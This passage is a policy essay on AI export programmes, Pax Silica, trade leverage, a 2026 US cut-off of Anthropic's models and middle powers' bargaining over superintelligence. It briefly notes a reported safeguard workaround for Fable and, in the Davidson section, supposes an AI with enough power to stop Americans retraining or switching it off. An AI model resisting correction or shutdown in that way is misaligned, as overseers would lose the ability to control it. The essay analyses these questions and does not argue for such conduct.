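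Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, and American diplomats offer them to foreign buyers. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 on November 16. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33 groups and offers AI agents that run on its own cloud system, using its own models and other companies' (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

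Almost all the conditions apply to the sellers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) expects at least 51 percent of a package's hardware, by value, to be American, and excludes member companies from "countries of concern". It does not require the buyer's government to hold elections or change its laws. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the AI models for a package sold in its home country. Sellers must explain how they will meet American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones. The programme could therefore spread technical standards, though these are a small part of a political system.

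The programme doesn't necessarily involve a subsidy either. Designated packages may get diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for government loans, but the government guarantees none of these. The government's Export-Import Bank launched its ExportAI initiative in May and promised "potentially billions" in financing (EXIM, 2026). The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the bank could lend up to $135 billion in total and had lent about $34 billion, but had not disclosed how much would go to AI or at what interest rate.

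Only the discount on a loan's interest rate is a subsidy. A buyer who borrows $1 billion at 5 percent instead of 7 saves $20 million a year but still has to repay the $1 billion. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the Export-Import Bank and the government's development lender can together provide about $305 billion over six years. If they lent all of it to buyers of American AI at 2 percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy would reach about $6 billion a year. That is roughly 0.02 percent of American output, or one twenty-fifth of the half percent in the client country example. But much of the money will go elsewhere, since the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that they may put all its remaining capacity into energy and minerals.

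American companies have much more money than the government lenders. IFP expects the largest of them to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, and they already account for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. Government support gains no influence over a buyer who would have bought the same package without it. IFP therefore recommends spending the money where American and Chinese firms compete closely, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, rather than in the Gulf or the European Union.

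Governments in those places are also the most wary. IFP notes that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to deal with both Washington and Beijing, and that most countries want American technology without depending on it. Some may not need much of it yet. A one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled.

A deal with Qatar shows more clearly what Washington asks of foreign governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the terms. The United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, including 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. In return, Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities, and American officials will monitor its compliance.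 The announced terms do not require Qatar, an absolute monarchy, to change its system of government. Qatar is paying for the chips, so the benefit it receives is permission to buy them. This makes the deal a trade preference, like membership of Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

So far, American policy mostly helps sell products, despite the executive order's broader aims. It could have more influence if the products became hard to give up. A government that ran its tax office on subsidised American AI might keep using it after the subsidy ended, because replacing it would be expensive. IFP recommends promoting American-run cloud services partly for this reason. But dictatorships and democracies can use the same software to collect taxes, so continued use would not by itself spread American institutions.

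### Chinese training and free models

China offers developing countries training and technology, usually without asking for political reform. In its September 2024 action plan on AI capacity-building, the Chinese government promised joint research, help with digital infrastructure, and ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. It also stressed respect for each country's sovereignty.

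China attaches foreign-policy conditions to its money, and expects the governments it helps to recognise Beijing rather than Taiwan. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries, and found that the China Development Bank could demand early repayment if a borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China. Like American aid to members of the Security Council, this money buys diplomatic support without changing domestic institutions.

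Training might spread a system more directly. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, reported in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it studied had attended Chinese courses on managing media and information. Vietnamese officials took such a course in 2017, and the next year Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that closely resembled China's. Vietnam was already a one-party communist state with strict censorship, so it may have needed little persuasion, and China didn't have to pay it to pass the law. The course made China's system easier to copy, so it was partly a subsidy and partly a case of elite emulation.

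Chinese companies also subsidize adoption by giving away their models, though largely for commercial reasons. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, so the giver can't withdraw it if a government refuses to cooperate. It therefore can't be used to reward a government for reforming, because the government has the model either way. The same is true of Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model.

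A free model could still carry some of its makers' political views. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Users can retrain a model to change this, though most won't go to the trouble. Before those tests, the American company Perplexity had retrained one of DeepSeek's models to answer questions it used to avoid, such as those about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

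Free models probably matter more for limiting what rival suppliers can demand than for the influence they give the country that releases them. Suppose an American package is worth $100 million a year to a foreign government, and a free Chinese model running on rented computers is worth $80 million after costs. The government will accept American conditions only if they cost it less than $20 million a year. If American models pulled so far ahead that the free alternative was worth only $30 million, the United States could demand concessions worth up to $70 million a year. China's free models can therefore limit American influence even in countries where they don't give China any influence.

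## Trade preference and the power to cut off access

A leader can also influence foreign governments by giving them better access to its markets or technology and threatening to take it away. The leader may lose nothing by granting this preference, since both sides normally gain from trade. The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) why trade can still give one side power over the other. Either government can stop the trade, but the smaller country usually has more to lose.

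Suppose a large country has an income of 6,000 units, a small one has an income of 100, and they trade 30 units' worth of goods a year. The trade is worth 0.5 percent of the large country's income and 30 percent of the small one's. If it stopped, and each country could replace two-thirds of its value elsewhere, each would lose 10 units. The large country would lose about 0.17 percent of its income, or a month's growth at 2 percent a year. The small country would lose 10 percent, as in a severe depression. If the large country threatened to stop the trade and the small country's government believed the threat, that government would have reason to accept any demand that cost less than 10 percent of income.

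The volume of trade can understate how much a country depends on it, though. The small country might sell a metal that the large one couldn't get anywhere else. If factories producing 300 units depended on that metal, the large country would lose 5 percent of its income when trade stopped. The small country would still be more vulnerable, but it could make threats of its own.

Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. During the Depression, countries such as Bulgaria and Romania struggled to sell their crops. Germany bought them, often above world prices, and paid in credits that the sellers could spend only on German goods. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Hirschman noted that such trade also creates allies inside the smaller country. Tobacco growers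 with only one large customer will press their government to stay on good terms with it.

Bulgaria adopted anti-Jewish laws modelled on Germany's in the winter of 1940–41 and joined the Axis in March. But German troops were by then waiting across the border in Romania, so trade doesn't fully explain these decisions. Yugoslavia also depended heavily on German trade, yet its officers overthrew the government two days after it joined the Axis, and Germany invaded. In 1978 Hirschman criticised his own theory for neglecting such resistance. He argued that a small country may think about little except its dependence and work harder to escape it, while a large country has many other concerns.

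### Chokepoints

A country can have this kind of power without being anyone's largest trading partner. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many global networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. In 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. Together with an oil embargo, this helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, though its political system stayed the same.

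AI has several chokepoints, including ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and the American companies' models. They give power because substitutes are poor. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger show that this power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of the entire supply. A standard formula from trade economics illustrates the point. If a buyer loses a supplier that accounts for a share s of its spending on some input, the effective price of that input rises by a factor of

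(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between suppliers. With σ at 3, the results are as follows.

| Leader's share of the buyer's supply | Effective price after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 90% | 3.2 times as high |
| 99% | 10 times as high |

A cut-off would hurt a buyer far less if it got 90 percent of its supply from the leader instead of 99 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could become a good deal more secure by diversifying modestly in a few key industries.

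Their main result is that when many countries try this, the world economy splits further than any of them wanted. Each country that expects coercion moves some of its business elsewhere, even at a higher cost. As countries leave, the leader's network becomes less useful to those that remain, so the next country finds it easier to leave too. The leader loses influence as this happens, so using its power too freely weakens that power, and it may gain from promising restraint.

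This check on the leader depends on buyers having adequate alternatives. If one country's AI pulled years ahead, buyers would have only poor substitutes, however much they diversified.

### Whether access changes policy

The evidence is mixed on whether trade preferences improve how governments treat their own people. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared trade agreements that made access conditional on respect for human rights with agreements that merely endorsed those rights. Governments in agreements with enforceable conditions became less repressive, as measured by abuses such as torture, killing and political imprisonment, while the other agreements made little difference.

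However, governments choose which agreements to sign, and a government that plans to torture people may avoid an agreement that would punish it. In 2013, Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt tried to account for this by comparing signatories with otherwise similar countries that hadn't signed, and the benefit of enforceable conditions largely disappeared.

Trade may have more influence on foreign policy. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) studied China's trade with Africa and Latin America between 1992 and 2006. The more a country traded with China, the more likely it was to vote with China at the United Nations on resolutions about human rights in particular countries. A government gives up very little by casting such a vote, and the same is true of the Security Council votes that American aid seems to have bought.

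China had less success when it tried to punish Australia. In 2020 the Australian government called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. More than a third of Australia's exports went to China, so on Hirschman's simplest measure Australia was very exposed. It still found other buyers for most of its barley and coal, but its winemakers suffered badly. China did not restrict Australian iron ore because it had no good replacement for it. Australia kept its policies, and China had lifted most of the restrictions by the end of 2024.

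These cases suggest that access can win votes and sometimes change policies, but there is little evidence that it has often changed who governs a country or how. None of them involved a technology as broadly useful as AGI would be, so the effects of losing a market for barley, for example, are a poor guide to what would happen if a country lost access to AGI that did most of its skilled work.

### Pax Silica

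Pax Silica is the largest attempt so far to build a preferential group around AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), they undertake to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and agree to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and on the security risks of foreign investment. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a tougher version, in which members would build only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Australia's copy omits that phrase, perhaps because some governments didn't want to single out China openly.

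Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the Pax Silica declaration as non-binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts the partnership with the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier American plan to control exports of AI technology that Washington rescinded in May 2025. When Carnegie compared them, Pax Silica had no licensing requirements.

Membership grew quickly. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026, plus a wider group of 35 countries that signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, members get access to shared investment opportunities, while the wider group has only symbolically agreed on a "common purpose" with the United States. Some members have received more concrete benefits. Simanjuntak, writing for the Asia Society Policy Institute, describes a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the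 Philippines as the main attraction for Manila.

The partnership asks for little that would spread American political institutions. Its commitments on regulation come closest. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the wider group's statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that signatories of another statement in June promised "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to explore exporting AI technology together. If governments followed through, American preferences would affect their domestic law but not how they gain power. Washington treats Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), both monarchies, as partners alongside Japan and Britain.

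On November 15, the seven founders and three other members, India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology and infrastructure. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying what needs protection, from software and materials to ports and power networks, and proposed five working groups. They didn't agree to any automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

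*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that its members' companies would lose markets if it excluded China. China has an obvious interest in this argument, but the loss it describes is real, and members would have to accept it for the partnership to become more than a statement of intent.

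#### The letter that Washington hasn't sent

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries in the wider group. In it, the department warned that countries couldn't combine Pax Silica with initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own", and urged them to "choose deliberately". The draft didn't mention China, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) sees the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework being non-binding.

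The draft has no deadline, no definition of a conflicting commitment and no penalty. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) relays an argument from Tech Times that Washington's real means of enforcement is its control over chips. Data centre owners have to replace their AI chips every few years, so they repeatedly need American approval. The threat has worked before, when G42, the UAE's leading AI company, removed equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei as it moved closer to the United States. G42 changed suppliers, and the UAE's government carried on as before.

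Governments may also doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who made it. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer asks whether they would want to bet on Donald Trump's policies when these might not last. A country that gave up Chinese technology in 2026 could find in 2029 that a new administration no longer offered anything in return.

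#### Kazakhstan joins both sides

The alarm in Washington was over Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, and three weeks later Kazakhstan and 28 other governments founded WAICO.

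Assel Bitabar, in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, shows how much the country depends on the United States. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. A planned $10 billion data centre project would need up to 100,000 more American chips. Two of Kazakhstan's main Kazakh-language models are built on Meta's published parameters. But Kazakhstan developed another national model with the Chinese company 01.AI. It also has minerals that the United States wants in order to reduce American reliance on China.

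Kazakhstan therefore resembles the small country with the scarce metal. Washington could refuse it chips, but would then risk losing a supplier it had recruited. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece by Allen Alekeyev in the Astana Times, reports that by November 9 Washington still hadn't sent the letter and Kazakhstan was still working with both sides. Alekeyev thinks the Kazakh government is trying to turn dependence into influence by hosting talks and helping to write rules while they are still unsettled. That may win it some attention, but chips will remain harder to replace than what Kazakhstan offers.

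Most of Southeast Asia is hedging in a different way. Singapore and the Philippines are the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica, while Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia made separate trade deals with the United States that cover minerals. Simanjuntak thinks such deals bring many of the same economic benefits without a public alignment with Washington. In Singapore, 66 percent of respondents to a 2026 survey would choose China over the United States if they had to, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Joining Pax Silica requires little of Singapore's government and helps it stay close to its main military partner while trading heavily with China, but membership would require much more if Washington sent the letter and enforced it.

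### The Fable and Mythos cut-off

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-American employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who ran a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute, records in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

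Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which were supposed to keep users from Mythos's powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in a narrow case and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, could do the same things without a workaround. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

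The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. In return for smoother relations, Anthropic said it would give officials new models to test before release, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

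Washington didn't demand anything from foreign governments during the cut-off, so the episode doesn't show whether such pressure would change their institutions. Anthropic was the party that changed its behaviour. But the episode did show that such a decision requires few people. Officials stopped foreigners from using two of the world's most capable models by sending a company a letter, without the votes in Congress that the Marshall Plan had needed. A small group that controlled the executive branch would already have this power, without having to automate anything or overthrow anyone.

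The cut-off was also mild. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's models stayed available, so most foreign users lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. Competition between American companies protects a foreign customer if one company cuts off access, but not if the government orders all of them to do so. The customer might then have to fall back on a Chinese model.

#### How allies reacted

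Simanjuntak reports that India asked the United States for assurances that it wouldn't happen again, and European leaders cited the episode as a reason to rely less on American models. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now probably lean a little more towards Chinese open-weight models. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, dismissed the pursuit of home-grown AI as "backward and counterproductive".

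Clayton and colleagues' theory would predict these reactions, but governments can talk about independence without acting on it. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25, while the cut-off was still in force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. A few days later, a Commission spokesman looked forward to more talks about access to Mythos, but insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

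A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit if governments built alternatives. Doing so takes years, so it is too soon to tell whether dependence on the United States has fallen.

### China's controls

China has chokepoints too. In April 2025, during its tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for several rare earth metals used in magnets and motors. Ford and Suzuki soon had to stop some car production for lack of parts, and easing the controls became a central American aim in trade talks. The United States led in AI and had the larger economy, but it couldn't quickly replace Chinese refineries.

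On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

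The exception for remote access matters because the supplier can end that access at any time, as Anthropic did in June. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models on their own servers instead of releasing them, China would gain the same power over its customers. Foreign governments would also lose much of their protection against an American cut-off.

### A plan for middle powers

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, have real economic or military weight but don't lead in the decisive technology. In a 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson proposes a plan for democratic middle powers that want to avoid American domination. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, but thinks the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. Under his plan, these allies would give that help in return for access to the best AI on the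 same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

The plan has two stages. In the first, middle powers would keep as much economic and military weight as they can. They would build data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, use AI widely so that cutting them off would be expensive for the supplier, and buy large stakes in the companies. They would also invest in factories and robots, and those with nuclear weapons would maintain their second-strike capability. In the second stage, they would use their remaining leverage to ensure that American superintelligence would refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson thinks success at either stage might be enough.

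The June order exposes a weakness in the first stage. A company's guarantees offer little protection if its government can overrule them. A data centre in Britain would still run an American company's model, and Anthropic obeyed its government within hours even though this meant cutting off all its customers. Owning shares in Anthropic wouldn't have helped either. British officials could try to seize the servers and keep the model running, but they would get no later versions, so the model would soon fall behind.

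#### The threat to side with China

Davidson recognises that middle powers need an alternative to pleading for access to American AI, and the only one he can see is China. If the United States refused them its best AI and China offered them access, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today.

Whether Washington would believe an ally's threat to switch to China depends on what the ally would lose by carrying it out. Suppose good relations with the United States are worth 100 to the ally, and 70 if Washington withholds its best models but continues to provide trade and military protection. Switching to China would add 15 through better AI but take away 40 through the loss of American trade and protection. That would leave the ally with 45, so it would be better off accepting the restrictions.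 American officials could work this out too, so they could withhold a great deal before the threat became believable.

The threat is hardest to believe from Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so if Taiwan sold China its best chips, it would give its main source of leverage to the government it most fears. Japan and South Korea host American troops partly for protection against China and North Korea. The Netherlands has more freedom because China poses little direct military danger to it, but ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, and Washington could try to block their sale to China.

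An ally could more easily refuse to supply the United States than change sides. Chipmakers depend on ASML for spare parts and maintenance, so the Dutch government could disrupt chip production well before America needed new machines. The effect of stopping chip sales would depend on how fast the United States was expanding. If its stock of AI chips were doubling every year, a year without new ones would leave it with half the computing power it would otherwise have had. That loss would be serious if superintelligence were several years away, but if it were only a few months away, the chips already in American data centres might be enough to develop it. An ally that cut off supplies could also lose access to American models within hours.

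Middle powers would also have to act together. If the Netherlands withheld its machines while Japan and South Korea accepted American terms, Washington could reward them and isolate the Dutch. Simanjuntak describes the same problem in Southeast Asia, where the Philippines and Indonesia have most of the region's critical minerals. The region's bargaining power depends on these two countries, but they have the most to gain from making their own deals. A country such as Britain, which makes few of the things America needs for AI, would have to hope that others bargained for it.

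China might not be a dependable alternative. Its draft controls suggest that it wants a say in who can use its best technology, and if it overtook the United States, it would have the same reasons to exploit its customers. Middle powers' threat to turn to China is most useful while the two countries are closely matched and both need partners. If either pulled far ahead, middle powers would have less bargaining power when they most needed protection.

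#### Agreements the leader couldn't break

Davidson suggests that allies could later demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise of access. The allies could then retaliate as quickly as Washington could cut them off. But using a kill switch would be an attack on the United States and would destroy the systems the allies wanted to use. A government that had just built superintelligence might also find a way to disable the switches first. Washington would agree to such terms only if it were desperate for chips.

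The second stage would require an even larger concession. In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States would lose little by giving up the ability to conquer its allies, since it doesn't want to conquer them, and would gain their cooperation. In his pessimistic case, a binding promise would have to survive any attempt to break it. Americans could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb its data centres, so the promise would be secure only if the AI had enough military and political power to stop them. To check this, allies would have to judge who would win a civil war between the AI and the American government, which they couldn't do by inspecting how developers had trained the model.

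Davidson expects any such arrangement to develop gradually, and wants middle powers to start with smaller requests while they still have influence. They could ask to see the rules for the US government's most powerful AI systems, and press for military AI that obeys international law. The US could grant both requests without giving up control of its AI. That makes them more realistic than the full plan, but it also means a later administration could reverse them.

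## Elite emulation and the spread of ideas

Elite emulation is the channel in premise 5 that requires the least effort from the leading power. Force, subsidies and trade preferences all require it to act, whereas foreign elites may copy a power that takes no interest in them, or even one they fear. Emulation is also the hardest channel for the leader to control, because the elites decide what to copy.

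### Learning, prestige and competition

Between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, the share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent. Over much the same period, governments sold state-owned companies and opened their economies to foreign capital. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett found in *The Global Diffusion of Markets and Democracy* that all three changes followed the S-shaped curve typical of how a new invention spreads, with a few early adopters, then a rush, then a levelling off. They consider four explanations (coercion, competition, learning and emulation) and accept that these often occur together. Their "emulation" excludes copying to learn or compete, so "prestige" is a clearer name for it.

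Leaders who copy to learn think a foreign model works and want the same results. Those who copy for prestige want to look modern or respectable. Those who copy because of competition may dislike the model but expect to lose wars, investment or customers to rivals who adopt it. For example, a government might open a stock exchange because exchanges seem to help companies grow, because every important capital has one, or because its companies are moving to an exchange in a neighboring country.

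| Motive | Whom leaders copy | What they copy | What would make them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The country with the best results in that field | The parts that work, adapted to local conditions | The model starts to fail |
| Prestige | The country with the highest standing | Visible features, including useless ones | The model goes out of fashion |
| Competition | The country their rivals are copying | Whatever gives rivals an advantage | Rivals abandon it |

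Competition can lead governments to adopt policies they don't admire, and AI policy already offers a mild example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the EU's rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, partly because it was worried about the competitiveness of European companies. The delay would move the EU towards the looser American approach.

### How elites come to share a hegemon's norms

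Leaders may copy a powerful state for practical reasons and later come to believe in what they copied. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, call this change in belief socialization and describe three ways it can happen. A hegemon can persuade foreign leaders through diplomacy, cultural exchanges and foreign study, so that their beliefs change before their policies do. It can use payments or threats to change their policies, and their beliefs may follow. Or it can occupy a country and rebuild its institutions, which local leaders gradually accept as their own.

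Elites can come to believe in a policy after adopting it, for several reasons. Suppose a finance minister cuts tariffs to get a foreign loan. The minister would rather tell voters that free trade is good for them than admit that a foreign government insisted on it. Defending a policy one doesn't believe in is also uncomfortable, and the minister becomes familiar with the arguments for free trade by meeting foreign colleagues who believe in it. After ten years the minister may sincerely support it. Ikenberry and Kupchan think that persuasion alone rarely has this effect. If they are right, emulation often depends on the other channels in premise 5 to get started.

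Ikenberry and Kupchan focus on elites because elites decide what a state does. Even a foreign idea that is popular with the public changes policy only if it wins over those in power or helps other people replace them. They expect this to happen mostly after wars and political crises, when the old leaders have lost credibility and their challengers need new ideas to build a coalition.

The British Empire provides two of their cases. Britain relied more on coercion in Egypt than in India, and had less lasting influence there. In India, British liberalism reshaped the political culture and made the country easier to rule. But Indian politicians, including Gandhi, Nehru and Jinnah, who had all studied law in London, later used the same liberal principles to demand independence. Foreign elites can therefore adopt a hegemon's ideas without remaining loyal to it.

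The theory supports premise 5 only in part, because it mainly concerns norms about international order, such as free trade and self-determination. After 1945 American officials tried to change how British and French leaders thought about empire and trade, but they rebuilt domestic institutions only in occupied countries such as Germany and Japan. It is also hard to tell whether a government believes in a hegemon's principles or merely obeys, because both kinds of government behave alike while the hegemon is strong, and Ikenberry and Kupchan study only the early years of each relationship.

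### Japan's change of army

In 1870, Japan's government officially chose France as the model for its new army. French officers had already trained some Japanese troops, and the French army had long had the best reputation in Europe. But by early 1871, Prussia and its German allies had defeated France.

Japan took years to switch from the French military model to the German one. A second French mission arrived in 1872 and stayed until 1880. In 1878 Japan set up an independent general staff on the German pattern, at the urging of officers such as Katsura Tarō, who had studied in Germany. A Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, came to teach at the staff college in 1885, and Japan reorganised its army into divisions in 1888. Many Japanese officers had learned French and trained from French manuals, so changing models was hard even after the German one was obviously better.

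Germany's victory brought it both prestige and a reputation for competence, so Japan could have made the switch for either reason. But Japan chose its models field by field, which looks more like learning than a pursuit of prestige. It modelled its navy on Britain's, and the sociologist Eleanor Westney describes in *Imitation and Innovation* (1987) how it based its police on those of Paris and its postal service on the British one. A government interested only in prestige would probably have copied Britain, the leading power, in everything.

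Japan looked abroad for models because it faced competition from Western countries. They had forced it to sign unequal treaties in the 1850s, and its leaders feared colonisation. Prestige also mattered to them. In 1883 the government opened the Rokumeikan, a hall where Japanese officials in Western dress danced with foreign diplomats. It hoped that Western countries would agree to revise the treaties if they considered Japan civilised.

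Self-interest influenced Japan's choice of constitution. In 1881 the minister Ōkuma Shigenobu proposed a British system, in which parliament would control the cabinet, and his colleagues forced him out. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, then went to Berlin and Vienna to study constitutional law. The constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's and made ministers answerable to the emperor rather than parliament. Britain was richer than Germany and had a much larger empire, but its system would have taken more power from Japan's rulers.

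Japan's leaders therefore had several successful foreign models to choose from, and they picked the one that suited them. If only one country had succeeded, they would have had less choice, though they could still have copied its factories and weapons without its constitution. Germany, whose model they chose, gained little loyalty from it. In 1914 Japan joined the war on Britain's side and captured the German colony at Qingdao.

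### The democratic wave after 1918

The democratic wave after the First World War is a better test of whether a whole political system can spread by example. Gunitsky, replying in the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, attributes the wave mainly to emulation, because the United States was largely unwilling to promote democracy directly. Germany and Austria became republics, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states began independence with elected parliaments.

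Ikenberry and Kupchan describe how President Woodrow Wilson tried to win Europeans over to a new international order of open diplomacy, disarmament and self-determination. Huge crowds welcomed him to France and Britain in December 1918. The two governments agreed to found the League of Nations, but also imposed heavy reparations on Germany and insisted on occupying the Rhineland. Ikenberry and Kupchan argue that Wilson had limited success because victory had kept conservative coalitions secure in both countries, so their leaders didn't need new ideas, and because he hadn't backed his programme with economic or military aid.

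In defeated and newly independent countries, by contrast, the emperors had gone and politicians needed a new basis for government. Wilson's ideas reached both groups of countries at the same time but had more effect on domestic institutions where the old rulers had fallen, as the theory predicts.

However, emulation wasn't the only motive. Germany also had an inducement. In October 1918 Wilson told it that he would demand surrender if he had to deal with its military rulers, and that month its government made the chancellor answerable to parliament, partly in the hope of better peace terms. The founders of Czechoslovakia and Poland also wanted the winning side to recognise their new states. German and Austrian social democrats had already been demanding democracy for decades.

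The new democracies didn't closely copy the United States either. The Czechoslovak constitution of 1920 and the Polish one of 1921 followed the French pattern of a strong parliament and a weak president. The leading power's system spread only in the broad sense that other countries became democracies.

Most of them didn't stay democratic. Poland had a coup in 1926, Germany and Austria became dictatorships in 1933, and Estonia and Latvia followed in 1934. Gunitsky thinks such waves recede partly because the leading power loses interest and surviving autocrats learn how to resist. The coalitions that brought down the old regime also fall apart once they have nothing else in common, and early enthusiasm fades in countries that lack the conditions for democracy.

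### Admiration for Nazi Germany

Germany had about six million registered unemployed when Hitler took power in early 1933 and fewer than one million by 1937. In the United States, by the usual estimate, about one worker in seven was still unemployed in 1937. Many foreigners concluded that dictatorship dealt with a depression better than democracy did. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister in the First World War, visited Hitler in 1936 and wrote a newspaper article comparing him to George Washington.

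The comparison with America was misleading. Economic historians estimate that both economies grew by roughly 8 percent a year between 1933 and 1937, and that Germany's was still less than half the size of America's. Germany had reduced unemployment partly through rearmament and conscription, and its statistics left out many of the women and Jews it had driven from their jobs. Foreign elites were responding to one visible figure, unemployment, which had fallen dramatically for reasons that were unclear.

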